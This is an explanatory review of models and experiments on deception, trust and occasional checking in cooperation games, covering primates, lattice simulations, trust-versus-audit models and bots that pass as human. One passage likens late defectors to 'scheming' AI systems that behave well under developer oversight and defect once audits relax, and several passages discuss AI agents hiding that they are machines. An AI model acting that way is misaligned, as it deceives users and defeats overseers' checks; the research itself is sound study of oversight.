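They scored 24 species from 0 to 3 by how many of three behaviours each shows: forming coalitions, sharing food, and caring for others' young. The sample had three prosimians (a group that includes lemurs), seven New World monkeys, ten Old World monkeys and four apes. For deception, they used a 1990 catalogue of observations by primate researchers and added later reports. An act counted as deceptive if it came from the animal's normal repertoire but was likely to mislead another individual to the actor's advantage, whether or not the animal intended this.

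The analysis controlled for how closely related the species are, how much research each had attracted, and the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Among free-ranging animals, each additional cooperative behaviour was associated with an increase of 0.96 in log(deception rate + 1) (standard error 0.34). With captive animals included, the increase was 0.72 (standard error 0.23). If the logarithms are natural, these increases correspond to multiplying the rate plus one by about 2.6 and 2.1. Relative neocortex size had no significant effect in either analysis, although earlier work had linked it to deception.

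This pattern fits coexistence better than collapse. If deceivers appeared only briefly before open defectors took over, deception should not be most common in the most cooperative species. But the comparison cannot show how much deceivers reduce cooperation in these species, or whether cooperation collapsed in populations where both cooperation and deception are now rare.

The data are also weak. McNally and Jackson caution that the data consist almost entirely of anecdotes, which are open to conscious and unconscious bias, and that recording a cooperative behaviour as simply present or absent is crude. They describe the result as initial support for their hypothesis, not an authoritative test.

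### When players meet only their neighbours

In a well-mixed population, a successful deceiver can exploit cooperators everywhere. In *Costly hide and seek pays*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed the same three types on a square lattice, where each player meets only its four nearest neighbours and copies strategies only from them.

They use McNally and Jackson's game but scale payoffs so that b − c = 1 and fix q at 1, so the disguise never fails. Cooperators recognise open defectors with probability 1 − s, the detection rate. The main results use b = 1.3 and c = 0.3.

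Before turning to the lattice, Szolnoki and Perc worked out when all three types could be in balance in a well-mixed population. Two conditions have to hold:

sbc < d < (1 − s)b, and d < c

With s = 0.2, d therefore has to lie between 0.078 and 0.3. Above 0.3, deceivers earn less than cooperators and disappear. The conditions ensure only that there is a mixture in which all three earn the same. A population wouldn't necessarily stay there, and McNally and Jackson found no stable mixture when q is constant.

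On the lattice, all three types persist because each type beats one of the others. When detection is perfect, a cluster of cooperators spreads into open defectors, since cooperators earn 1 from each other and the defectors at the edge get nothing from them. Deceivers spread into cooperators because a disguise lowers their payoff less than helping would. Open defectors spread into deceivers because they don't give up any payoff for a disguise, which is useless when nobody nearby helps. In the simulations, these invasions appeared as waves travelling across the lattice. Each place passes from cooperation to deception to open defection and back to cooperation, while each type's overall share of a large lattice stays steady.

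In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) tested how much this depends on local interaction. Players could signal an intention to cooperate before a one-round game. Unconditional cooperators helped everyone, conditional cooperators helped only those who signalled, false signallers signalled and then defected, and silent defectors defected without signalling. Conditional cooperators and false signallers paid a reasoning cost. With b = 1.2, c = 0.2 and a reasoning cost of 0.1, silent defectors took over the well-mixed population when payoffs strongly influenced imitation. On a lattice with the same payoffs, conditional cooperators, false signallers and silent defectors survived in similar numbers through the same three-way cycle.

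Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, extended that model to all eight combinations of signal and response. In well-mixed populations, defectors still dominated. On the lattice, the outcome depended on the reasoning cost. At a cost of 0.02, seven strategies coexisted and cooperation was fairly common. At 0.1, false signallers exploited the conditional cooperators, and cooperation fell into what the researchers call a "valley of deception". At 0.18, false signalling could not survive the cost, and cooperation recovered. Above 0.25, conditional cooperation could not survive it either, and open defection took over. A cycle can therefore keep cooperation from disappearing but leave it at a low level.

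### Why a costlier disguise can help deceivers

Paradoxically, cycles can also make deceivers more common when disguise lowers their payoffs more, as Szolnoki and Perc found over a range of these payoff reductions.

The well-mixed payoffs show why. Suppose that cooperators always recognise open defectors, so s = 0 and open defectors earn nothing. For the three types to be in balance, the other two must also earn nothing on average. Deceivers break even when b·x_C = d, so a more expensive disguise requires more cooperators to exploit. Cooperators break even when (b − c)x_C = c·x_X, so more cooperators in turn require more deceivers to hold them back. With b = 1.3 and c = 0.3, the balance is:

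| Cost of disguise, d | Cooperators | Deceivers | Open defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 26% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 51% | 33% |

Doubling the cost doubles the share of deceivers and reduces the share of open defectors by the same amount. A well-mixed population spirals away from these equilibrium shares. On the lattice, the shares settle at values different from those in the table, but the share of deceivers still rises and that of open defectors still falls as d increases.

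Szolnoki and Chen (2020), in *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, showed that this is a general feature of such cycles. When they made any one type slower to abandon its strategy, the type that preys on it always benefited most. Slowing cooperators in this way led to more deceivers, slowing deceivers led to more open defectors, and slowing open defectors led to slightly more cooperators. Raising d has the reverse effect, because it handicaps deceivers directly but the open defectors that prey on them lose most.

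The paradox holds only while open defectors survive. Once they have died out, any further increase in d reduces the share of deceivers. With b = 1.3 and c = 0.3, deceivers disappear from the lattice when d exceeds about 0.4.

That is still above 0.3, the most they can bear in a well-mixed population. On a lattice, a deceiver lowers the payoffs of the neighbours who might otherwise outcompete it. At d = 0.35, a deceiver surrounded by cooperators earns 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. A neighbour whose other three partners cooperate earns only 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, so it is likely to copy the deceiver.

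### Why better detection may not help

In Szolnoki and Perc's model, getting better at recognising defection helps cooperators only up to a point, because they become better at spotting open defectors but still cannot recognise deceivers.

With b = 1.3, c = 0.3 and d = 0.2, open defectors take over when the detection rate is low. At a somewhat higher rate, cooperators survive alongside them, and at a still higher rate, deceivers appear too. Beyond that point, better detection reduces the number of open defectors, which had been limiting the deceivers. Deceivers then replace the open defectors, and the share of cooperators hardly changes.

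When cooperation requires a larger sacrifice, better detection can reduce cooperation. With b = 1.7, c = 0.7 and no deceivers, cooperators take over the lattice if the detection rate exceeds about 52%. When deceivers are present, Szolnoki and Perc found that an intermediate detection rate can still produce a population made up entirely of cooperators, while a higher rate produces a mixture of all three types. At the intermediate rate, enough open defectors survive to drive out the deceivers, and cooperators then defeat the open defectors.

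This last result is fragile because it depends on extinct types being unable to return in the simulations. At d = 0.05, one of the costs they studied, a new deceiver among cooperators would earn 1.65 from each neighbour, while cooperators earn 1 from each other. Deceivers could then invade, with no open defectors left to stop them.

### Disguises that can fail

The assumption that a disguise is perfect matters most for disguises that greatly reduce a deceiver's payoff, which paradoxically seem to serve deceivers well. By McNally and Jackson's condition, with b = 1.3, c = 0.3 and s = 0, a disguise that reduces the payoff by 0.02 has to work more than 78% of the time for deceivers to invade a well-mixed population of cooperators. One that reduces it by 0.2 has to work more than 92% of the time.

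Both signalling models keep this assumption, since conditional cooperators believe every signal. In Szolnoki and Perc's (2015) *Reentrant phase transitions and defensive alliances in social dilemmas with informed strategies*, by contrast, informed cooperators give up ε of their payoff to learn each partner's strategy, and no defector can fool them. Informed defectors also give up ε, but they can exploit only unconditional cooperators, who don't check anyone.

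Cooperation persists in this model, again through cycles. Informed cooperators beat both kinds of defector, but unconditional cooperators beat informed ones because they avoid the checking cost. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators, so even perfect detection doesn't eliminate defection. The model also assumes that two uninformed defectors who meet each lose more than ε, whereas two defectors in the donation game lose nothing. This assumption makes it easier for informed cooperators to replace uninformed defectors.

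*The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (Hartvigsen, 2026) studied deception that works only some of the time. Players on a lattice use tit-for-tat, but they rely on each partner's report of its last move. Each player tells the truth with some probability, which can change over generations, and lying carries no penalty.

Populations that began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors ended up as honest cooperators if players initially told the truth at least 75% of the time. If players initially did so less than about 70% of the time, lying defectors took over. This fits the view that deception can end cooperation, but only once deception is common enough.

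The model complicates that reading. Its lying defectors still cooperate about half the time, because they too believe false reports. They average 2.5 points per game, compared with 3 for honest cooperators and 1 for honest defectors. Hartvigsen also describes the population of honest cooperators as stable, but the paper's own invasion calculation implies that a single lying defector could spread through it. If so, the 75% threshold describes how a mixed population develops and doesn't show that honest cooperators are safe from a liar who arrives later.

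## The view that occasional checking is enough

Checking every partner in every encounter takes a lot of effort. In a lasting relationship, an agent can instead watch a new partner closely at first, then check only occasionally once the partner has behaved well. On this view, a few unpredictable checks can deter cheating with a small fraction of the effort of constant checking.

Han and colleagues turned this idea into a model, circulated in 2020 and published in 2021. They define trust as this reduction in checking. The definition draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described trust as a shortcut that spares people from working out everything that could go wrong. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* that an observer can measure this kind of trust in both people and machines without knowing their inner states. The definition also separates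 trust from cooperation, which many earlier experiments treated as the same thing.

### Five strategies

The players are in a repeated donation game, and finding out what a partner did in a given round costs ε. Han and colleagues compare five strategies:

| Strategy | What it does | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates | Never |
| Open defector | Always defects | Never |
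| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move | Every round |
| Truster | Plays tit-for-tat until its partner's good rounds outnumber the bad ones by θ, then cooperates; returns to tit-for-tat for good if a check reveals a defection | Every round at first, then with probability p |
| Late defector | Plays tit-for-tat until it reaches the same threshold θ, then always defects | Every round until the threshold |

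The late defector deceives by actually cooperating for the first θ rounds, exactly as a truster does. Even a perfect check in those rounds would not distinguish the two, so a truster can detect the defector only by checking again later.

### What late defection pays

Suppose the game lasts r rounds. Two trusters cooperate throughout, and each earns an average per round of

b − c − ε[θ + p(r − θ)]/r

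The last term is the cost of checking. Each truster makes θ checks before it trusts its partner and then an average of p(r − θ) more.

When a truster meets a late defector, the outcome depends on how long the cheating goes undiscovered. The late defector is certain to exploit the truster in the first round after the threshold. It does so in the second with probability 1 − p, in the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The expected number of exploited rounds is therefore

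E = [1 − (1 − p)^(r−θ)]/p

and the average payoffs per round are:

- Late defector: [θ(b − c − ε) + bE]/r
- Truster: [θ(b − c − ε) − cE − ε(r − θ − E)]/r

In the first θ rounds both players cooperate and check, so each earns b − c − ε. In the next E rounds the late defector gains b per round and the truster loses c. After that both defect, so the late defector earns nothing, while the truster still loses ε each round because it has gone back to tit-for-tat.

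The default values are b = 2, c = 1, r = 50, θ = 3 and ε = 0.25. Putting them into these formulas gives the payoffs of a rare late defector, one that meets only trusters:

| Checking rate, p | Exploited rounds, E | Late defector's payoff | Trusters' payoff among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| 0.10 | 9.9 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 18.2 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 37.6 | 1.55 | 0.98 |

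At p = 0.25, the late defector earns 2.25 in the first three rounds and 8 in the next four, or 10.25 over the whole game. An honest truster earns more than four times as much. At p = 0.01, the late defector does much better than the trusters and spreads. The two earn the same when p is about 0.035, which amounts to fewer than two checks in the 47 rounds after the threshold.

A truster paired with a late defector loses more from checking than from being exploited. At p = 0.25, it loses 4 to exploitation and then 10.75 on checking a partner that never cooperates again. Its average payoff is −0.25 per round, compared with 0.045 when two late defectors meet. In a large population of late defectors, trusters would therefore need a share of about 29% before they could grow. If trusters stopped checking and defected for good after the first bad check, about 10% would be enough.

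### Known and unknown endings

These formulas are for exactly 50 rounds, but Han and colleagues describe a relationship that ends at random, after 50 rounds on average. With a random ending, the checking rate needed to deter late defection falls to about 2%, close to the result of the simple calculation for a buyer and an assistant.

Occasional checks work best in relationships with no foreseeable end, because cheating is much harder to deter when the players know exactly how many rounds they will play. Suppose a defector behaves like a truster for 47 rounds and defects only in the last three. With p = 0.25, it can expect to earn about 4.6 in those three rounds, compared with 3 for an honest player. Its average over the game is about 0.96 per round, so it can invade a population of trusters, who earn 0.93. When the end is known, this defector is therefore more dangerous than the model's late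 defector, which defects as soon as it can.

### When trusters prevail

In their main analysis, Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 players with rare random switches in strategy. Trusters were most common when the cost of checking was between 0 and about 0.3. When checks were free, the population spent most of its time playing either the truster strategy or tit-for-tat. As the cost rose, tit-for-tat declined quickly because it requires a check every round. At high costs, open defectors took over.

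Han and colleagues then compared these results with those from a population of only tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and open defectors. Adding trusters and late defectors increased cooperation at every checking cost they examined, even when a check cost about as much as helping. A larger share of cooperative strategies can't explain the increase, because that share fell from two of three to three of five.

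With the model's default values and no trusters or late defectors, players cooperate about 73% of the time if checks are free but only 33% if each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.25. Adding the two strategies raises the second figure to 58%. Trust therefore restores more than half of the cooperation lost when checks reduce payoffs, even though late defectors can exploit trusters.

Trusters still don't hold the population permanently. They earn 0.93 per round because checking lowers their payoff, while an unconditional cooperator among them never checks and earns 1. At the default values, a single unconditional cooperator has about a 1.4% chance of taking over a population of trusters, compared with about 0.13% for a single late defector. Trust therefore usually breaks down as tit-for-tat does, with unconditional cooperators taking over first and defectors of either kind then invading.

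The length of the relationship and the stakes also matter. Han and colleagues multiplied b and c by an "importance" factor while leaving ε unchanged. In relationships of 20 rounds, open defectors were the most common strategy when the stakes were a tenth of the default, because cooperation was worth too little to justify any checks. Trusters did best at intermediate stakes. At 1,000 times the default, they almost disappeared and late defectors dominated, because trusters had too few rounds to make up for being exploited. Longer relationships made trusters the most common strategy over a much wider range of stakes.

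The model supports occasional checks on a shopping assistant that makes a long series of moderately important purchases. It gives much less support for trusting an assistant with a few very large purchases.

### The best level of trust

More checking protects trusters from late defectors but lowers their own payoff, so Han and colleagues found that an intermediate rate serves them best whenever checks cost something. Solving the model at ε = 0.25 gives the percentage of time that the whole population uses each strategy:

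| Checking rate, p | Trusters | Late defectors | Open defectors | Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperators | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33 | 17 | 30 | 20 | 54 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 17 | 27 | 17 | 58 |
| 0.15 | 41 | 17 | 26 | 16 | 58 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 19 | 26 | 15 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 16 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 41 | 31 | 17 | 30 |
| No trusters or late defectors | – | – | 67 | 33 | 33 |

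The results hardly change between one check in four rounds and one in ten, so trusters don't need to find the best rate. Below one in ten, cooperation falls quickly. At one check in twenty rounds (p = 0.05), trusters still earn more among themselves than a rare late defector does, but the population spends almost as much time in late defection as in trust. Because chance also affects which strategies spread, a safe checking rate has to be well above the break-even point of 0.035.

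Han and colleagues found that trust makes cooperation less common in one parameter region, where checks reduce payoffs only slightly and trusters rarely make them. Without trusters, tit-for-tat limits defectors with little loss of payoff, but adding these trusters lets late defectors spread. When checks don't reduce payoffs and p = 0.01, cooperation is about 63%, compared with 73% when neither trusters nor late defectors are available.

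The general pattern held when Han and colleagues raised the trust threshold to 5 or 10 rounds. It also held for a range of imitation strengths, although when payoffs strongly influenced imitation, trust evolved only at low checking costs.

### Mistakes by players and by checkers

Perret and colleagues extended the model to players who sometimes do the opposite of what they intend. A single mistake between two tit-for-tat players starts a long series of retaliations. A truster doesn't notice mistakes its partner makes between checks, so cooperation continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust strategies increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in about 2% to 3% of their moves. Trusters were less common at higher error rates, but they still made up a considerable part of the population at 5%.

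Perret and colleagues also studied games in which cooperation is easier to sustain. In the stag hunt, where a player does best by cooperating when its partner cooperates, trust strategies helped only if players made mistakes. Lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in that game and reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. The best level of trust therefore depends on how tempting it is to defect.

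In all of this work, checks never err. False alarms would harm trusters less often than tit-for-tat players, because trusters check less. If each check of an honest partner had a 2% chance of giving a false alarm, a tit-for-tat player would have about a 64% chance of at least one in 50 rounds, compared with about 26% for a truster with p = 0.25. But after one false alarm, a truster in this model would never trust that partner again and would keep checking for the rest of the game.

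Missed defections are more dangerous. If late defectors can fool a check with probability q, the effective rate of checking is p(1 − q). At p = 0.25, late defection becomes profitable once defectors fool more than about 85% of checks. Occasional checking can therefore withstand fairly good disguises, but not the perfect ones that some models of deception assume.

Han and colleagues assume that late defectors know θ, which they call the worst case for trusters. In practice, a seller might have to spend money studying its customers to learn when they start checking less often, and customers could make this harder by hiding their habits. A defector that defects too soon is caught immediately, because the truster is still checking every round.

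That protection would be weak against a system that predicts its users well. Perret and colleagues suggest modelling AI agents as a separate population that has a lower cost of checking and predicts when people will trust it. The existing model gives both sides the same payoffs and the same five strategies, unlike Bashir and colleagues' model of users and AI makers. Perret and colleagues also compare late defectors to "scheming" AI systems, which behave well under close oversight by developers and pursue other goals once it relaxes. In that comparison, ε corresponds to the cost of an audit.

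### Why would anyone keep checking?

A truster in the model checks at a fixed rate p, whatever it has seen. But like the buyer with an honest assistant, it would earn more by checking less often. In a population where everyone else uses p = 0.25, a truster with p = 0.01 would earn 0.98 per round instead of 0.93. This advantage would favour ever lower rates until late defectors became profitable. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that they hold θ and p fixed and suggest letting both evolve.

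*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) analysed a related problem for a supervisor who cannot commit to a checking rate. One example is a donor country deciding whether to keep funding a recipient. The agent can work to maintain the quality of what it provides, but the supervisor learns the quality only by paying for an inspection. Because quality persists, a good inspection result remains informative for some time.

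The supervisor therefore stops inspecting for a while after each inspection. While its trust is high, it approves everything without looking, and the agent makes no effort. Trust gradually declines until the supervisor begins to inspect at random, at a constant rate, and the agent makes some effort only from that point. If the supervisor could commit to a fixed inspection rate, it could keep the agent working all the time. Giving a truster a fixed p assumes this kind of commitment.

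Making inspections easier doesn't necessarily help. Achim and Knoepfle show that the supervisor may then inspect so often that the relationship loses much of its value to the agent. With less to lose, the agent may stop making any effort. Han and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about easy checks because the trusters in their model don't check more when checking becomes easier.

In Achim and Knoepfle's model, low trust can either end the relationship or lead to recovery, with the agent working hard until an inspection restores its reputation. Trusters never give a partner this second chance. Perret and colleagues note that allowing it might increase cooperation in the long run but would also let defectors repeatedly rebuild trust to exploit it.

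### How often people check

Experiments offer some evidence that people behave like the truster. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) had 152 students play a 12-round game in fixed pairs. In each round, the first player could take a safe 15 tokens for each of them or trust the partner. A trusted partner could share, which gave the first player 30 tokens and the partner 25, or keep 50 and leave the first player 5. Some first players learned automatically what their partner had done. Others had to ask, either for free or for 5 tokens, a third of the gain from successful trust.

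First players who could check for free did so all 233 times they trusted their partner. When a check cost 5 tokens, they checked in only 46.9% of cases. Most checks came early, and from about the sixth round most acts of trust went unchecked. First players reduced their checking only if their partner had behaved well at the start. This is close to what a truster does, although nobody had told the participants to do this.

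The cost of checking didn't make people less willing to trust. First players trusted their partner 70.6% of the time when checks cost money, 69.4% when checks were free and 63.9% when the information came automatically. These differences were not statistically significant, and total earnings were also about the same.

But the partners noticed the pattern. They expected fewer checks as the game went on, and many cheated in the later rounds. With costly checks, first players' share of the joint earnings fell from 47.0% in the first half to 39.0% in the second. With free checks, it fell only from 47.9% to 44.8%. First players did not foresee this because they expected their partners to be equally honest in every version of the game. Occasional checking preserved cooperation here, but the checkers received a smaller share of the benefits.

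The published version of *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2017) adds a condition in which first players could never find out what their partner had done. Pairs still obtained almost half of the available gains. Evolutionary models with purely payoff-driven players don't predict this, so some of the cooperation in the other conditions probably didn't depend on checking either.

Goeschl and Jarke (2014) cite folk theorems showing that players in infinitely repeated games can sustain cooperation even when observation is very expensive. These results require the players to communicate or share a random signal, and they do not hold when the game has a fixed number of rounds, as it did in the experiment.

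Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2021), in *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?*, studied free checks in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma. The second player could look at the first player's choice before making its own, and both learned the outcome at the end of the round either way. Second players looked about 80% of the time, with no lasting decline over the game, which fits the idea that when people do check less, they do so to avoid the cost. They looked about as often whether or not the first player would find out.

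Across the versions of the experiment, players cooperated in 72% of choices when the first player learned about the check, compared with 58% when it stayed hidden. The simplest test of this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), but a regression that used every round found a clear effect. Drouvelis and colleagues suggest that a visible check signals that the checker is a conditional cooperator, since someone who plans to defect regardless has little reason to look. The model of trusters leaves out this benefit because its players never respond to being checked.

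People seem more reluctant to be seen checking when they deal with strangers. In *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020) let 37 participants look at up to 25 of a partner's past decisions before deciding whether to trust that partner once. Participants looked at fewer decisions when each one cost 5 cents, and also when looking was free but they believed the partner would learn how much they had looked. Most thought a partner would be less likely to return their trust after extensive checking.

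Ma and colleagues also tested how people decide that they have seen enough. The best explanation was that they stop once their uncertainty about the partner falls to a level they can tolerate. The worst of the four tested was that they count good and bad acts and stop when the difference reaches a fixed number. A truster decides whom to trust in essentially this way. With θ = 3, it would treat 13 good rounds and 10 bad ones the same as 3 good rounds and no bad ones, although the first partner defected almost half the time.

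## The view that concealment can help cooperation

Some researchers argue that people sometimes cooperate more because an agent hides something from them. Testing this claim requires comparing cooperation with and without concealment. It also matters whether cooperation would continue if the concealment ended.

### Bots that pass as people

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, made this comparison with 698 people, whom they recruited online in late 2017 and early 2018. Each participant played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, either another participant or a bot. About half received a true description of their partner and the rest a false one:

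| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 170 people | 180 people |
| **Partner was a bot** | 160 people | 188 people |

The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. Cooperation between humans declined over the 50 rounds, while cooperation with the bot stayed roughly constant.

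The label had the opposite effect. People cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. A bot that passed as human therefore did better than a real human, but one known to be a bot did worse, at least until cooperation between humans had declined to the same level.

The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after allowing for what the partner had done. The gap then lasted for the rest of the game without narrowing significantly. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*. The team told another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot as a human, but these people behaved like those who had received no such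 advice.

The bot's own behavior may have helped to sustain the gap. S++ starts with a target equal to the payoff from mutual cooperation and lowers that target when it earns less. People defected more when they knew they were playing a bot, so the bot lowered its target further and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The results of later rounds therefore reflect this feedback as well as people's attitudes.

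In this experiment, the false label raised cooperation from the early rounds to the last, but nobody tested what would happen if players learned the truth halfway through. S++ is a conditional cooperator that hides only the fact that it is a machine, unlike the deceivers that McNally and Jackson modelled. Its partners also benefited, since those who cooperated more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), but a defector could use the same disguise to exploit them.

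### Consent and expectations

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept that higher joint earnings do not amount to consent, and argue that the people who deal with bots would have to decide whether to allow concealment. A bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians out of the jury's sight. They acknowledge that blind auditions also promote fairness, whereas hidden bots may conflict with respect and dignity. Unlike people dealing with a hidden bot, the jury also knows at each audition what is being concealed.

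Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher who commented on the study for Scientific American, thinks people should be able to find out afterwards whether they were dealing with a bot. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, in Nature Middle East (2019), favoured a right to know in most situations, or at least when the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

A public policy of allowing disguise would also change what people believe about their next partner. Suppose people know that 30% of their partners are bots posing as humans. Suppose also that their cooperation falls in proportion to the chance that a partner is a bot, by ten points when they are certain. They will then cooperate three points less with everyone. Compared with a world in which every bot identifies itself, bots receive seven points more cooperation and humans receive three points less. Average cooperation is the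 same in both worlds, because 0.3 × 7 equals 0.7 × 3. On these assumptions, disguise increases total cooperation only while people underestimate how common it is.

### Language models that people can talk to

Results from more recent experiments differ on how much disclosure reduces cooperation. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three 50-round games against GPT-4 Turbo, labelled as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. The label significantly affected how much people cooperated, though the sample was small.

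Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite three other studies from 2025 in which people cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI. They also describe earlier evidence that people expect a machine to be as cooperative as a human but feel less guilt about exploiting it. If so, assuring people that a bot is cooperative may do little good, because they already expect it to cooperate and are more willing to exploit it.

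Their own experiment suggests an honest alternative to disguise. They had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that lasted five rounds on average. Most played against GPT-5.2, knowing that it was an AI, and some could chat with it:

| Partner | Chat | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | About 77% |

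One conversation raised cooperation by 35 points, more than three times the disclosure penalty in the 2019 experiment. The AI's lead over human partners was of borderline significance overall and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the last three of the seven games. Anwar and Georgalos did not test human pairs without chat, so people may still penalise an AI that cannot talk. They also did not test a disguised AI, which might have done better still, although disguise has much less to add when an openly artificial partner can reach 84% cooperation.

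Chat may also make people less careful. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which fitted 40% of participants. With the AI, tit-for-tat was the best fit for nobody, and 40% seemed to cooperate unconditionally. The two strategies are hard to tell apart when partners rarely defect, and GPT-5.2 almost never defected first. Its partners lost little by trusting it, but unconditional cooperators would have no protection against a model that chatted equally well and then defected.

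### Cooperation that starts from a false belief

People can also be wrong about how cooperative a community is. The University of Pennsylvania's *Obscuring the truth can promote cooperation* reports that some file-sharing companies in the days of Napster falsely claimed that all their users shared files. *False beliefs can bootstrap cooperative communities through social norms* (Morsky and Akçay, 2021) models how such a claim could become true.

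In the model, people feel good about contributing to a shared resource when others contribute, and guilty about holding back. Each person has a threshold, the share of members who must seem to cooperate before that person will too. If everyone believes that a share x of members cooperates, a share F(x) is willing to cooperate. When members can see the true share x, it changes at the rate F(x) − x, so it rises when more people are willing to cooperate than currently do.

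Morsky and Akçay's main examples use thresholds that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the average threshold is 50%, cooperation is stable at about 99% and at just under 1%. A community that starts above 50% rises to the higher level, and one that starts below 50% falls to the lower. They call this a coordination dilemma.

If the average threshold is 70%, only the low level of cooperation is stable, a situation they call a cooperation dilemma. When everyone believes that 99% cooperate, 93% are willing to. Once people see that only 93% cooperate, the share willing to do so falls to 87%, then to 81%, 70%, 51%, 17% and finally below 1%.

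The full model adds newcomers who all believe that 99% of members cooperate, whatever the truth. They learn the true level over time, and informed members may become disillusioned and leave. Both happen faster when the gap between the claim and reality is larger. When the community has settled, with some people inside it and some outside, the share of members who know the truth is

1/(1 + leaving rate/learning rate)

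Cooperation can rise when informed members leave more quickly, because the group then has a higher proportion of naive members, who cooperate more. Some of the remaining informed members see this and start to cooperate too.

In the coordination dilemma, the false belief is needed only to start cooperation. Solving the equations for the 50% threshold shows that a community cannot stay at a low level of cooperation if more than about 17% of its members are naive. Cooperation then climbs to 99%, which makes the naive members' belief true, and it can continue even if everybody knows the facts.

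In the cooperation dilemma, the deception has to continue, because cooperation would break down without new recruits who believe the claim. If the leaving and learning rates are equal, half the members are naive and about 85% cooperate. If the leaving rate is half the learning rate, a third are naive and only about 33% cooperate, nearly all of them naive. Some parameter values produce cycles in which the community fills with optimistic newcomers, then empties as they become disappointed and leave.

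File-sharing software offers some anecdotal support. Morsky and Akçay describe the program Morpheus, which displayed the total numbers of users and shared files. These totals suggested that people shared a great deal, although most shared relatively little. Another network, Gnutella, added an option to share only with users who also shared files. The option rewarded sharing but also revealed how many people did not share, and it did not clearly increase cooperation. Neither case compares the same community with and without a false claim.

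Accurate information can sometimes increase cooperation too. Morsky and Akçay cite evidence that publicising how many people pay their taxes can increase compliance. This works when people underestimate how much others cooperate.

The model's main weakness is that newcomers never learn to discount the claim. Former members do not warn them, and even people who left disappointed eventually become willing to rejoin. If newcomers in the cooperation dilemma came to expect exaggeration and believed that only 50% cooperated, just 16% of them would cooperate. The model also deliberately leaves out punishment, reciprocity and choice of partners, which concealment would weaken because they work better when people know who cooperates. Morsky and Akçay acknowledge that there may be a trade-off.

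### Hidden agents that reward fairness

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) studies artificial agents that change how people treat one another. It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Simulated people who know nothing about each other and copy successful strategies end up offering almost nothing and accepting offers that low.

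The artificial agents reward fairness in two ways. They are more likely to accept larger offers, and they estimate the smallest share that each person will accept and offer exactly that. Holding out for a larger share therefore pays. When artificial agents took part in a tenth of encounters and people could not recognise them, populations ended up in one of three states:

- People converged on a fairer division, as the designers intended.
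- They continued to offer and accept almost nothing.
- They demanded large shares but offered smaller ones, so they rejected each other's offers and reached agreement only with the artificial agents.

A substantial range of starting conditions led to each outcome. Agents can avoid the last outcome if they treat an even split as the point at which they accept half of all offers. Successful populations then divide the sum equally.

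With that point set at a quarter of the sum, the agents succeed only if they distinguish sharply between good and bad offers. Cimpeanu and Stewart's formula requires their acceptance rate to rise from about 27% to 73% as the offer increases from 23% to 27% of the sum. If the rate rose more gradually, people would have too little reason to be generous, because a larger offer costs them money in the nine-tenths of encounters that involve other people. The agents also cannot be sure of disrupting a population that already offers nothing, since a second formula implies that they would have to take part in at least 58% of encounters to guarantee it.

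The hidden agents in these simulations promote fairness through the incentives they create. The baseline is a population with no artificial agents, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding them helps.

Cimpeanu and Stewart also asked when an agent would earn more by revealing that it is a machine. They assumed that people might make different offers to a known machine, or demand a different share from it. Disclosure could also help the agent estimate what people will accept and so have fewer offers rejected. For any given person, the agent does best by either always revealing itself or never doing so.

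In one example, people offer 40% of the sum and demand at least 40%. Disclosure prevents a tenth of the cases in which the agent offers too little. If the agent would otherwise offer too little half the time, and people's demands do not change, disclosure benefits the agent as long as it reduces people's offers by no more than about 5%, from 40% to 38% of the sum. If the agent would offer too little only a tenth of the time, the limit falls to about 1%. In this example, the better an agent can already predict people, the less it gains from disclosure. The calculation covers only the agent's payoff, so it does not show whether people would be better off.

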